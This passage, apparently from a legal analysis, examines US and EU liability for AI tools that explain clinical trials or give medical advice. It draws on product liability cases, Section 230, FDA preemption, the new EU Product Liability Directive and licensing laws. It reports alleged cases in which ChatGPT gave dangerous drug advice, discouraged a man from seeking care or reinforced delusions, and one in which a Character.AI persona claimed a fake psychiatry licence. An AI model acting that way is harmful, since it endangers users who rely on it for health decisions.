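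The family's evidence was also weak. They did not prove that the leaflet lacked a required warning, and the black-box warning in force at the time covered only children and adolescents. The leaflet contained suicide warnings, some of which applied to adults, and the family offered no evidence that anything in it was false. It is therefore uncertain how the court would have ruled on a leaflet with a plain error.

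Four years later, another panel of the same court let a suit against a software company continue. Kathleen Hardin had taken lamotrigine, the generic form of Lamictal. According to the California Court of Appeal's *Hardin v. PDX, Inc* (2014), she suffered complete blindness and permanent scarring from a severe skin reaction. The leaflet from her Safeway pharmacy left out a warning about serious and sometimes fatal rashes. Hardin said the leaflet was the only information she had received, and she would not have taken the drug if she had seen the warning.

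Wolters Kluwer Health had written the full eight-section leaflet, which included the warning. PDX supplied the software that pharmacies used to print it. In 2005, after regulatory guidelines came out, PDX changed the software so that pharmacies could no longer print a five-section version. Safeway asked PDX to restore that version. PDX agreed, but only after Safeway released it from liability and promised to cover PDX's losses. Their agreement acknowledged that the full leaflet would better help patients avoid harm.

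The trial court dismissed the claims against Wolters Kluwer, following *Rivera*, but let those against PDX proceed. The appeals court agreed. It relied on the doctrine of negligent undertaking, under which a company that agrees to perform a service for one party can owe a duty of care to others whom the service protects. PDX evidently knew that enabling the short leaflet could put patients at risk.

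PDX pointed out that even the short leaflet carried a notice to patients that it did not cover every side effect. The court held that such a notice could help show that PDX had acted carefully, but could not determine whether PDX owed a duty. In *Rivera*, by contrast, similar notices had helped show that the publisher owed no duty. This is probably the most important difference between the two decisions for a maker that displays "not a substitute for medical advice" under every answer.

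PDX also argued that information is not a product. A month after issuing its opinion, the court added a paragraph responding that Hardin's complaint was about the software, not the information it produced. The court did not decide whether she would win on that theory. At this early stage, she needed to show only that her claim had minimal merit.

Boranian (2014), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device companies, objected to the decision. He argued that leaflet publishers owe patients no duty because they do not make or sell the drugs and have no contact with the patients, and he noted that suits against such publishers had almost never succeeded. His argument is stronger for Wolters Kluwer, which had published the warning, than for PDX, which changed its software so that a pharmacy could leave the warning out.

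### Whether a language model resembles a book, a chart or an author

The maker of an explainer tool would compare it to a book, since both give people ideas and facts in words and leave them to decide what to do. If every sentence about a trial could lead to strict liability, the maker might stop the tool from discussing side effects, which would leave patients worse informed. The comparison works best for version 1, the fixed summary of STAREE, and almost as well for version 2, which answers questions about the trial.

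An injured user would compare version 4 to Jeppesen's chart. It takes her cholesterol, blood pressure and medication list and estimates what a statin would do for her. Like Jeppesen, its maker converts technical data into a form people can act on, and she has no practical way to check the result. If the tool reports a cardiovascular risk of 4% when its own method should give 15%, it fails to produce the result it was designed to produce, which is how *Winter* described defective software.

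The maker could reply that a conversation, unlike a chart, has no correct version. In another Jeppesen case, a California court noted that the chart broke the company's own design standards by omitting the highest land near an airport. A tool that answers any question has no comparable specification, so it is harder to tell a defective answer from an incomplete one. This argument helps version 2 much more than version 4, whose estimate can be checked against the method.

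The comparison with an author concerns negligence. Putnam could point to the people who had written the mushroom guide, but a company that generates an explanation with its own model has no outside author. It trained the model and can test the answers and change how the model produces them. That weakens the main reason for excusing publishers, which is that they would otherwise have to investigate someone else's work. Under *Jones*, a publisher is also responsible for its employees' writing, which could affect version 1, where the maker's own editor checks and corrects the page.

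However, nobody at the company wrote the sentence that misled the user, or read it before she did. The law on authors is also unsettled, and treating the company as an author would give her only a negligence claim. She would still have to show that reasonable testing or a different design would have prevented the error. That may not be difficult when the drug is a widely used statin and the side effect is well known.

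A court can treat the tool's words as expression and its software as a product, as the *Hardin* court was willing to do for the moment. That separation is harder to make for a language model, because its words come directly from the way its maker built it. In *Hardin* the software omitted text that already existed, so the plaintiff could identify the fault without criticising anyone's writing.

### *Garcia* and the design of a chatbot

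A federal court in Florida applied this approach to a chatbot in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, decided on 21 May 2025. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after long conversations with fictional characters on the Character.AI app. She sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. The company argued that its app was a service rather than a product, and that the First Amendment barred all her claims.

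Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She acknowledged that courts generally do not treat ideas, words or information as products. But Garcia also complained about the design of the app, which did not verify users' ages, offered no way to report problems, gave characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent content. The judge held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from such defects rather than from ideas or expressions within it. She relied partly on a case in which a Florida court treated the Lyft app as a product after a driver allegedly distracted by it hit someone.

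The judge also found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, because the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control that risk. If other courts accept this reasoning, the maker of an explainer tool will have trouble relying on the rule that protected Putnam.

The judge said she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment. The company had argued mainly by analogy to video games and social media, without explaining why words strung together by a language model were expressive. Whether the output is speech matters because *Winter* protected books partly for the sake of free speech. An explanation of a clinical trial looks more like ordinary protected speech than a fictional character's flirtation does. But courts may treat advice to one person differently from publication to everyone, a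 distinction associated with *Lowe v. SEC*.

The claims against Google are relevant to a start-up that builds its tool on another company's model. Under Florida law, a component maker can be liable if the component is defective, or if the maker substantially participates in integrating it into a finished product that is defective. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology and the computing power that Character.AI depended on. The judge found this sufficient, but said it would not have been enough for Google merely to make similar technology publicly available.

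The ruling decided only whether the allegations, if true, could support the claims. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that such early victories might give plaintiffs false hope. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes the case as part of a broader trend in which courts look at how software functions and no longer accept that it can never be a product. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

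*Garcia* would help a patient who claimed that a tool kept chatting after she described an emergency, or that it gave a risk estimate without asking about her kidney disease. It would help less if her only claim were that one sentence about a trial was false. Yet a lawyer can describe nearly any false sentence as a failure of training or testing. If courts accept that description, *Winter* will do little to limit defect claims against language models. If they reject it, users will be able to bring defect claims over age checks and warning screens, but not over the answers that harmed them.

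### Suits over chatbots' medical advice

Most of the cases after *Garcia* concern suicide, delusions and violence. On 3 February 2026 Judge Murphy signed an order in the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) to coordinate suits against OpenAI in California's state courts. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that there were twelve suits and that they alleged, among other things, that ChatGPT had reinforced delusions and told people how to harm themselves. Coordination puts the cases before one judge but does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

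In April, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt a federal suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and then himself. The ruling addressed whether the case overlapped too much with the state ones, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), so it did not decide whether wrong information can make a product defective. In March, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, a verdict discussed in SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The verdict shows that a jury can blame software design for injuries, but it concerned social media features, not the accuracy of an answer.

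At least three suits filed in 2026 are about medical advice. In May, the parents of Sam Nelson sued OpenAI over his 2025 death from a combination of Xanax, alcohol and kratom, a plant-based drug. They allege that ChatGPT advised him to take Xanax for nausea caused by a high dose of kratom (Pain News Network, *Lawsuit Claims ChatGPT's 'Unlicensed Practice of Medicine' Led to Teen's Death*). Their claims include strict product liability and negligence. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg Law that the conversations took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT that was no longer available, and that ChatGPT was not a substitute for medical care (*OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*).

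Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI on 22 July. He says he had symptoms of a pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs, for six weeks while ChatGPT attributed them to something else. According to Quartz's (2026) description of the complaint, ChatGPT told him to rest at home in a recliner and said he would need professional attention only after eight to ten more episodes. Doctors eventually found clots in both lungs and said his immobility had probably made them worse.

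His lawyers' press release, Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, lists eight claims, including negligence and breaches of California's consumer protection and privacy laws. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026).

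The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* called Winters's suit the first known to seek liability for a general-purpose chatbot's bad medical advice, though Nelson's parents had sued over drug advice two months earlier. The plaintiffs in both suits also ask the court to stop ChatGPT Health, though in Winters's suit only until independent auditors find it safe. In another case, described in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026), a man alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on mental health treatment.

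These are allegations, and the versions of ChatGPT involved may have performed worse than current ones. The alleged advice is also closer to version 5 of the statin tool, which tells a patient what to do, than to an explanation of research. If Winters won, we would learn fairly little about whether a company is liable when its tool misdescribes a trial.

OpenAI is contesting a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Lack of knowledge would be harder to argue if a patient had typed her symptoms and medicines into the chat. OpenAI also raises a First Amendment defence, and Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports the plaintiff's reply.

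### Section 230 and generated text

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects websites from liability for what their users post. A court may not treat an online service provider as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information.

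An explanation generated by a language model doesn't fit section 230's protection well, because the maker's own system produces the text. At a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text would fall outside the law. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have taken the same view. Character Technologies did not rely on section 230 when it asked the court to dismiss *Garcia*.

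A maker can still argue that the information in a summary comes from the trial report and that the user's question determined what the tool wrote. Courts have protected search engines that display extracts from other people's pages and have asked whether a company materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. These rulings would help a tool such as Paper Plain when it takes a reader to a passage in the original paper, but much less if the harm came from an error the tool introduced in its own wording.

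The California Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning in *Hardin*. PDX claimed protection under section 230 because Wolters Kluwer had written the leaflets. The court rejected the defence because Hardin was suing over PDX's decision to modify its software to omit warnings automatically. A summary is an edited version of its source, so a maker whose tool omits a serious side effect would be in a weaker position than PDX, which had not written any of the text.

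### Proving that the explanation caused the harm

A patient who establishes a duty and a defect must still prove causation, which can be hard with statins. Suppose a tool wrongly tells the 74-year-old woman that STAREE found no cardiovascular benefit, she stops taking atorvastatin, and two years later she has a heart attack. She first has to show that she stopped because of the explanation. A chat log and her own testimony might be enough, as Hardin's declaration was at an early stage of the case.

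She then has to show that she would probably have avoided the heart attack if she had stayed on the drug. Among people like those in STAREE, the drug would prevent about 30% of the events that occur without it. On that figure alone, there is about a 30% chance that stopping the drug caused her heart attack, and a civil court normally requires more than 50%. In the *Daubert* litigation over a morning sickness drug, the Ninth Circuit held in 1995 that statistical evidence had to show more than a doubling of risk. Going without atorvastatin raises the rate of events by only about 43%.

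Evidence about her own health could improve her case, and some states compensate patients for a lost chance of a better outcome, mostly in malpractice suits. But a wrong explanation given to a million people could cause many heart attacks without any one patient being able to prove that it caused hers. Liability works better for harms with a clear cause, such as Hardin's skin reaction or an overdose. When a tool slightly changes the risk for many users, regulators can do more than lawsuits by testing it before sale.

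### What device status would change

A finding that the tool was a medical device would help a patient argue that it was a product. A company that had registered its software with the FDA as a device would find it harder to argue to a jury that it had sold only ideas. But state courts decide what counts as a product under their own law, so the federal classification would not bind them.

She could also use device rules as evidence of what a careful company does. She can't sue just because a company broke those rules, but she may be able to sue under state law if it imposes a matching duty. In *Stengel v. Medtronic* (2013), the Ninth Circuit let a patient sue under Arizona law over Medtronic's alleged failure to report pain pump problems to the FDA.

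In return, the maker of a device might gain protection from lawsuits through federal preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. The device statute bars states from imposing safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic*, a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery after his doctor inflated it beyond the pressure on the label. The Supreme Court held, by eight votes to one, that he could not sue over the catheter's design or labelling, because the FDA had approved both and Medtronic could not make changes affecting safety without the agency's permission. A jury that demanded a safer design would have imposed an additional requirement.

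Patients can still sue if the company broke the FDA's requirements. The protection also depends on how thoroughly the agency reviewed the device. The Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing an application for premarket approval, compared with 20 hours on a review for substantial equivalence. Because of this difference, the Court had refused similar protection in *Medtronic v. Lohr* to a pacemaker that reached the market through the shorter review.

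An explainer tool would probably use the De Novo route rather than need premarket approval. When the FDA accepts a De Novo device into class II, it sets special controls, which can include specific tests and warnings. A maker might argue that these override a conflicting state claim. The Ninth Circuit accepted a comparable argument in *Papike v. Tambrands* (1997), where the FDA had prescribed the warnings on tampon boxes. The argument would protect the maker only on matters the FDA specifically addressed, and a broadly worded control requiring "adequate testing" would probably not qualify.

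Enforcement discretion provides no such protection. If the FDA declines to enforce device requirements against a statin tool, it has not approved the tool's design or warnings, so a state claim has no specific federal requirement to contradict. The same is true of software that is not a device. A company that stays outside FDA review saves the cost of approval, but it has to defend its explanations before a jury without an FDA decision to rely on.

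## EU liability for wrong health information

The leading EU case on wrong health information is about print, as it is in the United States. In *Winter*, American mushroom collectors lost because the court would not treat a book's ideas as a product. Thirty years later, the Court of Justice reached a similar result over a newspaper column. The EU has since extended its product liability law to software but not to information. An explainer tool is software that produces information, so it is unclear which rule applies when that information is wrong.

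### The horseradish poultice

On 31 December 2016, a regional edition of the Austrian newspaper *Kronen-Zeitung* printed a remedy for rheumatic pain. It told readers to rub oil or lard into the sore area and press freshly grated horseradish onto it for two to five hours, when it should have said two to five minutes. The columnist, a member of a religious order and an expert in herbal medicine, gave free advice in the paper every day. One reader kept the horseradish on her ankle for about three hours and took it off only when a toxic skin reaction caused severe pain, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021).

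A reader sued the newspaper publisher KRONE-Verlag over wrong health advice. Two Austrian courts dismissed her claim, and the country's supreme court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether a newspaper containing such advice could be a defective product. The Product Liability Directive of 1985, which applied at the time, made producers strictly liable for defects. The judgment, *VI v KRONE* (2021), quotes the directive's definition of a product as "all movables", including electricity.

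The Court ruled against the reader on 10 June 2021, reasoning that the directive covers movable things and not services. Whether a thing is defective depends on its inherent characteristics, which relate to its presentation, its use and when it went into circulation. The Court regarded the advice about horseradish as a service and the newspaper as merely its medium. The advice concerned neither the presentation nor the use of the newspaper, so it could not make the newspaper defective. The Court added that liability for services needs separate legislation. The Commission proposed such a law in 1990, but the EU never adopted it.

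The ruling protects the publisher, the printer and even the columnist from strict liability, but not from claims based on fault or a warranty. In the case note *Newspaper Advice That Causes Damage Is Not Covered by the Product Liability*, Mantrov (2023) agrees with the Court and observes that whether the publisher had editorial control over the text makes no difference. A newspaper could still be defective if its ink or paper caused a skin reaction.

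*Product Liability for Information Products?* (Machnikowski, 2022) accepts the result but not all of the arguments for it. The claim that the advice is unrelated to the newspaper's use is weak because people buy newspapers to read what is in them. The result is easier to defend on practical grounds, since a printer would otherwise have to pay for a columnist's mistake that no inspection of the paper could have revealed.

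### What the new directive covers

In September 2022 the Commission proposed two laws on liability for AI. *The European AI Liability Directives* (Hacker, 2022) recounts their history. The Commission has since withdrawn one of them, the AI Liability Directive, which dealt with fault-based claims. The other became the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Union, 2024). It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026; a correction in May 2026 settled this date. Older products stay under the 1985 directive.

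A software update may move an explainer tool already on sale from the old rules to the new directive, which treats a substantially modified product as newly supplied on the day of the update. A routine correction would not be a substantial modification. Replacing the underlying language model might be, if it changed the tool's performance in a way the maker's first risk assessment had not foreseen and also increased the risk.

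The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024, as adopted) expressly includes software in its new definition of a product. Recital 13, in the introduction, mentions AI systems and explains that software counts whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. It also states that information is not a product, so the text of an e-book or similar digital file falls outside the rules. Free tools are covered if the maker supplies them in the course of a business.

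Liability covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, but not purely financial loss. The patient can sue the maker of the tool and, if the language model inside it was defective, the company that made the model. Either may have to pay the full amount. If the maker is outside the EU, she can also sue its importer or authorised representative. The maker cannot exclude this liability in its terms of use.

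### Defect, evidence and presumptions

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, but courts also consider the needs of the product's intended users. A tool for patients therefore has to be safe for people who cannot check a dose themselves.

Warnings protect the maker less than they did in the American leaflet cases. Under recital 31, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a maker cannot escape liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". A notice that the tool makes mistakes may lower what people can reasonably expect of it, but it would not excuse a dangerous error in the task the maker sells it for.

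An error does not automatically prove a defect. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), a study by a group of European law professors, points out that some software errors are largely unavoidable and that the public cannot expect absolute safety. National courts will have to decide how reliable an explanation must be. Under the Directive, a better product does not make an earlier one defective, so a patient cannot win merely by showing that a newer model answers correctly.

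The maker has a defence if the defect could not have been discovered with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available, regardless of what the maker itself knew. This defence would rarely apply to a tool that contradicts a published trial, since anyone can compare its answers with the paper. The maker also cannot defend itself by showing that a defect arose after the sale if the defect came from software the maker still controls, such as an update.

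The patient has to prove the defect, her injury and the causal link between them. But if she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. For an explainer tool, this could include test results, conversation logs and records of changes to the model. The maker may have to compile the material and present it in an understandable form, and the court can protect trade secrets.

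The court must also presume some facts in her favour unless the maker disproves them:

- The tool was defective if the maker failed to disclose the evidence, if the tool broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the injury.
- A defect caused the injury if the injury is typical of that defect.
- The tool was defective, or the defect caused the injury, if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the fact in question is likely.

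The last presumption suits language models because recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of complexity. The patient does not have to explain how the system works or how that makes her case hard to prove.

These rules would be less helpful to a woman who stopped taking atorvastatin after a wrong explanation and later had a heart attack. Heart attacks have many other causes, so a court could not easily find that hers was typical of the defect. She would also struggle to show that stopping the drug was a likely cause, because the chance that it caused her heart attack is only about 30%.

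### Which states have adopted the rules

EU countries must write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished. Twelve other countries had draft laws, and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

Germany has since joined the first group. The Bundestag scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding (2026), *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that week, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). From 9 December the law will cover apps and AI systems (Nicolas (2026), *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria, where the horseradish case began, is late. Consultation on its draft ended on 12 November, and five days before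 the deadline the government had not yet put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky (2026), *Neue Produkthaftung*).

A delay matters to patients because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. An Austrian court would have to apply the existing statute, interpreting it in line with the new directive as far as the statute's wording allows.

The national laws will also differ somewhat. Finland will keep its rule that manufacturers cannot defend themselves by arguing that a defect was undiscoverable, while Germany keeps that defence for most products. The Finnish and Swedish drafts seem to make it easier for claimants to show that proving their case is excessively difficult. Reed Smith questions whether the Directive permits this, since it generally forbids states from adopting stricter or more lenient rules.

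### A wrong dose: information or defective software?

Suppose the 74-year-old woman asks a tool what dose the STAREE researchers used, and it answers 400 mg of atorvastatin a day instead of 40 mg. She takes ten of her 40 mg tablets a day and suffers severe muscle damage. The maker would argue that this is wrong information:

1. The Directive applies to products, and information is not a product.
2. The program ran normally. It accepted her question and displayed an answer, and only the number in the answer was wrong.
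3. The number harmed her because she believed it and acted on it, just as the newspaper reader acted on the word "hours".
4. A false statement remains information whether a columnist or a program writes it.
5. The maker therefore supplied wrong information, and she can recover only under other law, such as fault or contract.

She would argue that the software is defective:

1. Software is a product, and recital 13 recognises that it can cause damage "through its execution".
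2. The function of this software is to write answers. The sentence about 400 mg did not exist until the software ran.
3. The maker's choices in building and testing the tool affected how likely it was to produce such a sentence.
4. The public is entitled to expect that a tool for explaining trials to patients will not multiply a dose by ten.
5. The tool therefore lacked the safety people may expect, and its maker is strictly liable for the injury.

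The two arguments conflict over whether an answer is separate from the software that generates it. The Directive's treatment of digital files gives the maker some support. A design file for a 3D printer is a product because it controls a machine, while other digital files are not. By analogy, a wrong dose would be a defect if the software sent it to an insulin pump, but information if the software told it to a patient, because she decides what to do with it.

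The Directive still covers some information. It treats the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as a "related service", which counts as a component of the product. Wrong traffic data can therefore make the system defective, even though a driver reads the directions and chooses whether to follow them. A database of drug doses could likewise count as a component of an explainer tool if the tool's maker controls the database.

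*KRONE* also fits a language model badly, because the model determines what its answer says, whereas the printed newspaper had no influence on the advice in it. The same column on a website would have contained the same mistake. The ability to write answers seems to be as inherent a characteristic of a language model as any.

The European Law Institute applies the horseradish case to AI and reaches a similar conclusion. If a social media platform's system merely displays a user's post that says eight hours instead of eight minutes, the platform has the same protection as a newspaper. If the system generates the recipe from various sources and gets the time wrong, the platform is liable as the manufacturer of defective software. The institute would also hold the platform liable if badly trained software chose the one wrong recipe over several correct ones.

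A maker could still argue that it provides a service, which the Directive excludes. The institute would ask who chooses to use the software, who decides when to run it, who enters the data and who checks the output. With an explainer tool, the patient does all of these, so the tool is a product. If a doctor used it and passed on the result, the doctor would be providing a service, but the tool would still be a product for the purposes of its developer's liability.

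The best objection to the software argument is that it could make every false sentence from a chatbot a defect. But a product is defective only if it is less safe than people can expect, and a slightly incomplete answer may still be safe enough. It is also odd to hold a tool's maker strictly liable for a sentence that a newspaper could print without that risk, but the maker can test the tool and correct it for all its users, which is a reasonable ground for the difference. Bloomberg Law's *EU's New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages* gives a chatbot that induces someone to self-harm as an example of harm the Directive covers, and a chatbot can do that only with words.

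The software argument is therefore better for tool-generated text. However, the European Law Institute's criteria are tentative, and the Court of Justice has not yet ruled on the point.

### The wrong dose in three versions of the tool

In version 1, the fixed summary, the maker's argument should succeed because every reader sees the same page, which is the content of a digital file. A patient might instead blame the software that drafted the page. In *Veedfald* (2001), a Danish hospital prepared a kidney for transplant with a defective fluid made by another hospital run by the same authority. The Court held that strict liability could apply even though nobody had sold the fluid. By extension, a publisher that built its own language model might be liable as the model's manufacturer. The European Law Institute doubts whether this reasoning works when software and service are closely interwoven.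 The patient would also have to show that people are entitled to expect a drafting program to be safe without an editor checking its output.

In version 2, which answers questions about the trial, liability depends on where the 400 mg came from. If the tool wrote the number itself, the software argument applies, and a tenfold dose error comes close to an obvious malfunction. If the tool displayed a passage from a paper that contained the misprint, it acted as a medium, like the newspaper. The case is harder if the tool accurately reworded the misprint. The error came from the paper, but the patient could argue that a safe tool would have detected a dose far above the normal range. An American court held a chart maker liable for accurately depicting a faulty landing procedure, but no EU court has decided a comparable case about software.

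Version 4, which works on the woman's own records, is the clearest case of software. It has processed her data wrongly if it reports a 40 mg dose on her medication list as 400 mg, or her 15% cardiovascular risk as 4%. No publication contained her risk figure, so the tool had no existing information to pass on. The European Law Institute treats a similar app as a product. That app examines a photograph of the user's skin and advises whether to see a doctor. Proving harm from a wrong risk estimate could still be difficult, because the estimate injures her only through a decision she makes later, whereas an overdose leaves much clearer evidence.

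### How breach of device rules helps the patient

The new directive applies to software whether or not it is a medical device, so the maker of Version 2 can face strict liability even though Version 2 is probably outside the MDR. If the tool is a device, the patient may find it easier to prove a defect, because a court must presume one when the product fails to meet mandatory safety requirements meant to protect against the harm she suffered.

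Suppose the maker of version 4 calls it educational and sells it without a clinical evaluation or a notified body's certificate, and a court later decides that it was a device. The missing clinical evaluation would be good evidence of a relevant breach, because the evaluation is meant to show whether the product is safe for patients. A failure to tell lay users when to consult a professional would also be good evidence. A missing address on the label would not help the patient, because it has nothing to do with the risk of a wrong dose. The maker could try to rebut the presumption by showing that the tool was safe despite the breach.

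Under recital 46 of the Product Liability Directive, courts should presume that a product is defective if it lacks the means of logging that the law requires. The AI Act's requirement for automatic logs could trigger this presumption, but the requirement has been postponed, and a patient cannot rely on a breach of it until it applies.

If an authority orders a recall, a court must take that into account, but the recall does not by itself create a presumption that the product is defective. A court may also find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. All users of a given release of a tool use the same model, so one successful claim could help other patients. The maker would reply that the model gives different answers to different people.

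An MDR certificate protects the maker much less than premarket approval does in the United States. Compliance with the MDR is evidence that the tool was safe, but the maker has a complete defence only if obeying a legal requirement caused the defect.

### What is left to national fault law

The Directive leaves claims based on fault or contract to national law. A patient who relied on version 1, or whose doctor used a tool carelessly, has only these claims. They may also be a patient's only way to recover a purely financial loss, such as the cost of unnecessary private tests.

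The proposed AI Liability Directive would have given claimants common rules on evidence and the burden of proof in fault cases. The Commission withdrew it in 2025, so it now matters more whether a court treats a wrong dose as information or as a software defect. If the court treats it as information, the patient cannot rely on strict liability or on the Product Liability Directive's disclosure rules and presumptions. She has to prove carelessness under her national law's rules on evidence.

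National laws differ on when careless advice leads to liability. Section 1300 of Austria's civil code makes experts liable for negligent advice given in return for a reward, but makes other advisers liable only for harm they cause knowingly. Liability could therefore differ between a free summary and a paid subscription, although Austrian courts interpret "reward" broadly. The European Law Institute suggests that a patient may also be able to base a negligence claim on the maker's breach of the AI Act.

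## Professional advice, free speech and state chatbot laws

American states let injured patients sue, and they also control who may practise medicine. Anyone may publish a book about statins, but a person who examines a patient and tells her to take the drugs needs a licence. The distinction between speaking to the public and advising one person also affects how far the First Amendment lets governments regulate speech, and a chatbot can do both in the same conversation.

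### Newsletters and personal advice

The clearest statement of the distinction is in the Supreme Court case *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe ran a registered investment advice company until 1981, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) revoked its registration because of his criminal convictions, including one for misappropriating a client's funds. He kept selling newsletters that recommended particular stocks, and the SEC sued, arguing that he was working as an investment adviser without registration.

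Lowe won. The Investment Advisers Act exempts publishers of genuine financial publications with a general and regular circulation, and the majority read the Act as aimed at people who give "personalized advice attuned to a client's concerns". Naming a specific stock did not make a newsletter personal, because nobody had matched the recommendation to any subscriber's needs. This reading meant the majority did not have to decide whether the First Amendment allowed the government to license such newsletters.

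Justice Byron White, joined by two others, would have decided that question. He thought a licensing law regulates a profession when it applies to someone who "takes the affairs of a client personally in hand" and exercises judgment in light of that client's circumstances. Without this "personal nexus", he reasoned, the law regulates speech. As an example, he quoted an earlier opinion under which a state may require a licence to practise medicine but probably could not make it a crime to urge people to reject a school of medical thought.

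Lowe had also advertised a telephone hotline. The trial court barred him from advising subscribers by telephone, by individual letter or in person, and in the Supreme Court he did not contest the ban on personal advice by hotline. A chatbot looks more like the hotline than the newsletter, but not every answer it gives is personal advice. A woman who asks it how many people took part in the STAREE trial gets no personal advice, just as a caller would get none by asking what the newsletter said about gold.

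*SEC v. Park* (2000) comes closer to a chatbot. Park, known online as Tokyo Joe, sold stock picks through a website, e-mails and a members' chat room. A federal trial court refused to dismiss the SEC's fraud claims, partly because he had answered subscribers' individual questions in the chat room. Kry (2000), in *Once in Doubt*, called this an unjustifiably broad view of personal advice, because no one had alleged that Park tailored his picks to anyone, and a publisher who answers questions as a sideline resembles an editor replying to readers' letters. Kry distinguished such a publisher from someone whose main business is online consultation. That distinction doesn't help a chatbot's maker much, since the product's purpose is to answer individual users.

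Kry reads White's opinion as allowing the government to license advice only if the adviser tailors it to the recipient and the two have a person-to-person relationship. Version 4 of the statin tool meets the first requirement because it relates the trial to the woman's own results. The second is doubtful, since it's possible that nobody at the company knows she exists. Yet a health mode that keeps her records and compares each new test with the last one does part of what her doctor does. White was writing about human advisers, so his opinion doesn't settle the matter. But he asked what a speaker "purports" to do, which suggests that a court would look closely at how the company describes its product.

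### Medical practice acts

Every state forbids practising medicine without a licence. Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act defines medicine and surgery by their objectives, "the cure of diseases and the preservation of the health of man". According to Cooley (2026), the Act prohibits unlicensed people from practising medicine, purporting to practise it, or presenting themselves, by title or otherwise, as authorised to do so. The state can ask a court to stop a violation without showing that anyone was injured, under a section quoted in the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026).

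That petition, filed on 1 May 2026, is against Character Technologies, the defendant in *Garcia*. A state investigator searched its app for "psychiatry" and found a character named Emilie, described as a doctor of psychiatry. Emilie claimed to have attended medical school at Imperial College London, offered a psychiatric assessment and gave an invented Pennsylvania licence number. The company replies that its characters are fictional and that it tells users so through notices in the chat.

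Pennsylvania can argue that claiming to hold a licence was enough to break the law, whether or not Emilie gave any medical advice. An explainer tool that describes itself as software makes no such claim, so the state would have to show that the tool practises medicine. The statutory definition is not much help because it is so broad that, read literally, it covers diet books and gym instructors.

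The acts also fit software badly because they assume the practitioner is a person. A medical board checks a doctor's education and examinations, and can suspend her licence if she proves incompetent. A language model has no degree to check, and its maker may replace it within months. The maker cannot easily get a licence in its own name either, because some states restrict companies from practising medicine. A board can try to stop a tool that it thinks is practising medicine, but it has no ordinary procedure for testing the tool and approving it for a limited task.

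Utah, by contrast, authorised a pilot in which a company's AI renews routine prescriptions without a doctor, although the state's medical licensing board reportedly recommended suspending it immediately over patient safety (Becker, 2026, *States Confront Oversight Of Medical Chatbots While FDA Stands Down*).

Private plaintiffs also invoke the licensing laws. The parents of a woman with epilepsy who died in 2026 sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT effectively practised medicine by designing a schedule for tapering her off her anti-seizure drug (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). If the allegation is true, ChatGPT told a patient how to change her treatment, as version 5 does. A licensing law fits that conduct much better than a summary of a clinical trial.

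### The free speech objection

If the FDA required device clearance for a tool that explains published research, the maker could argue that the agency was licensing speech. Three Supreme Court cases support this argument.

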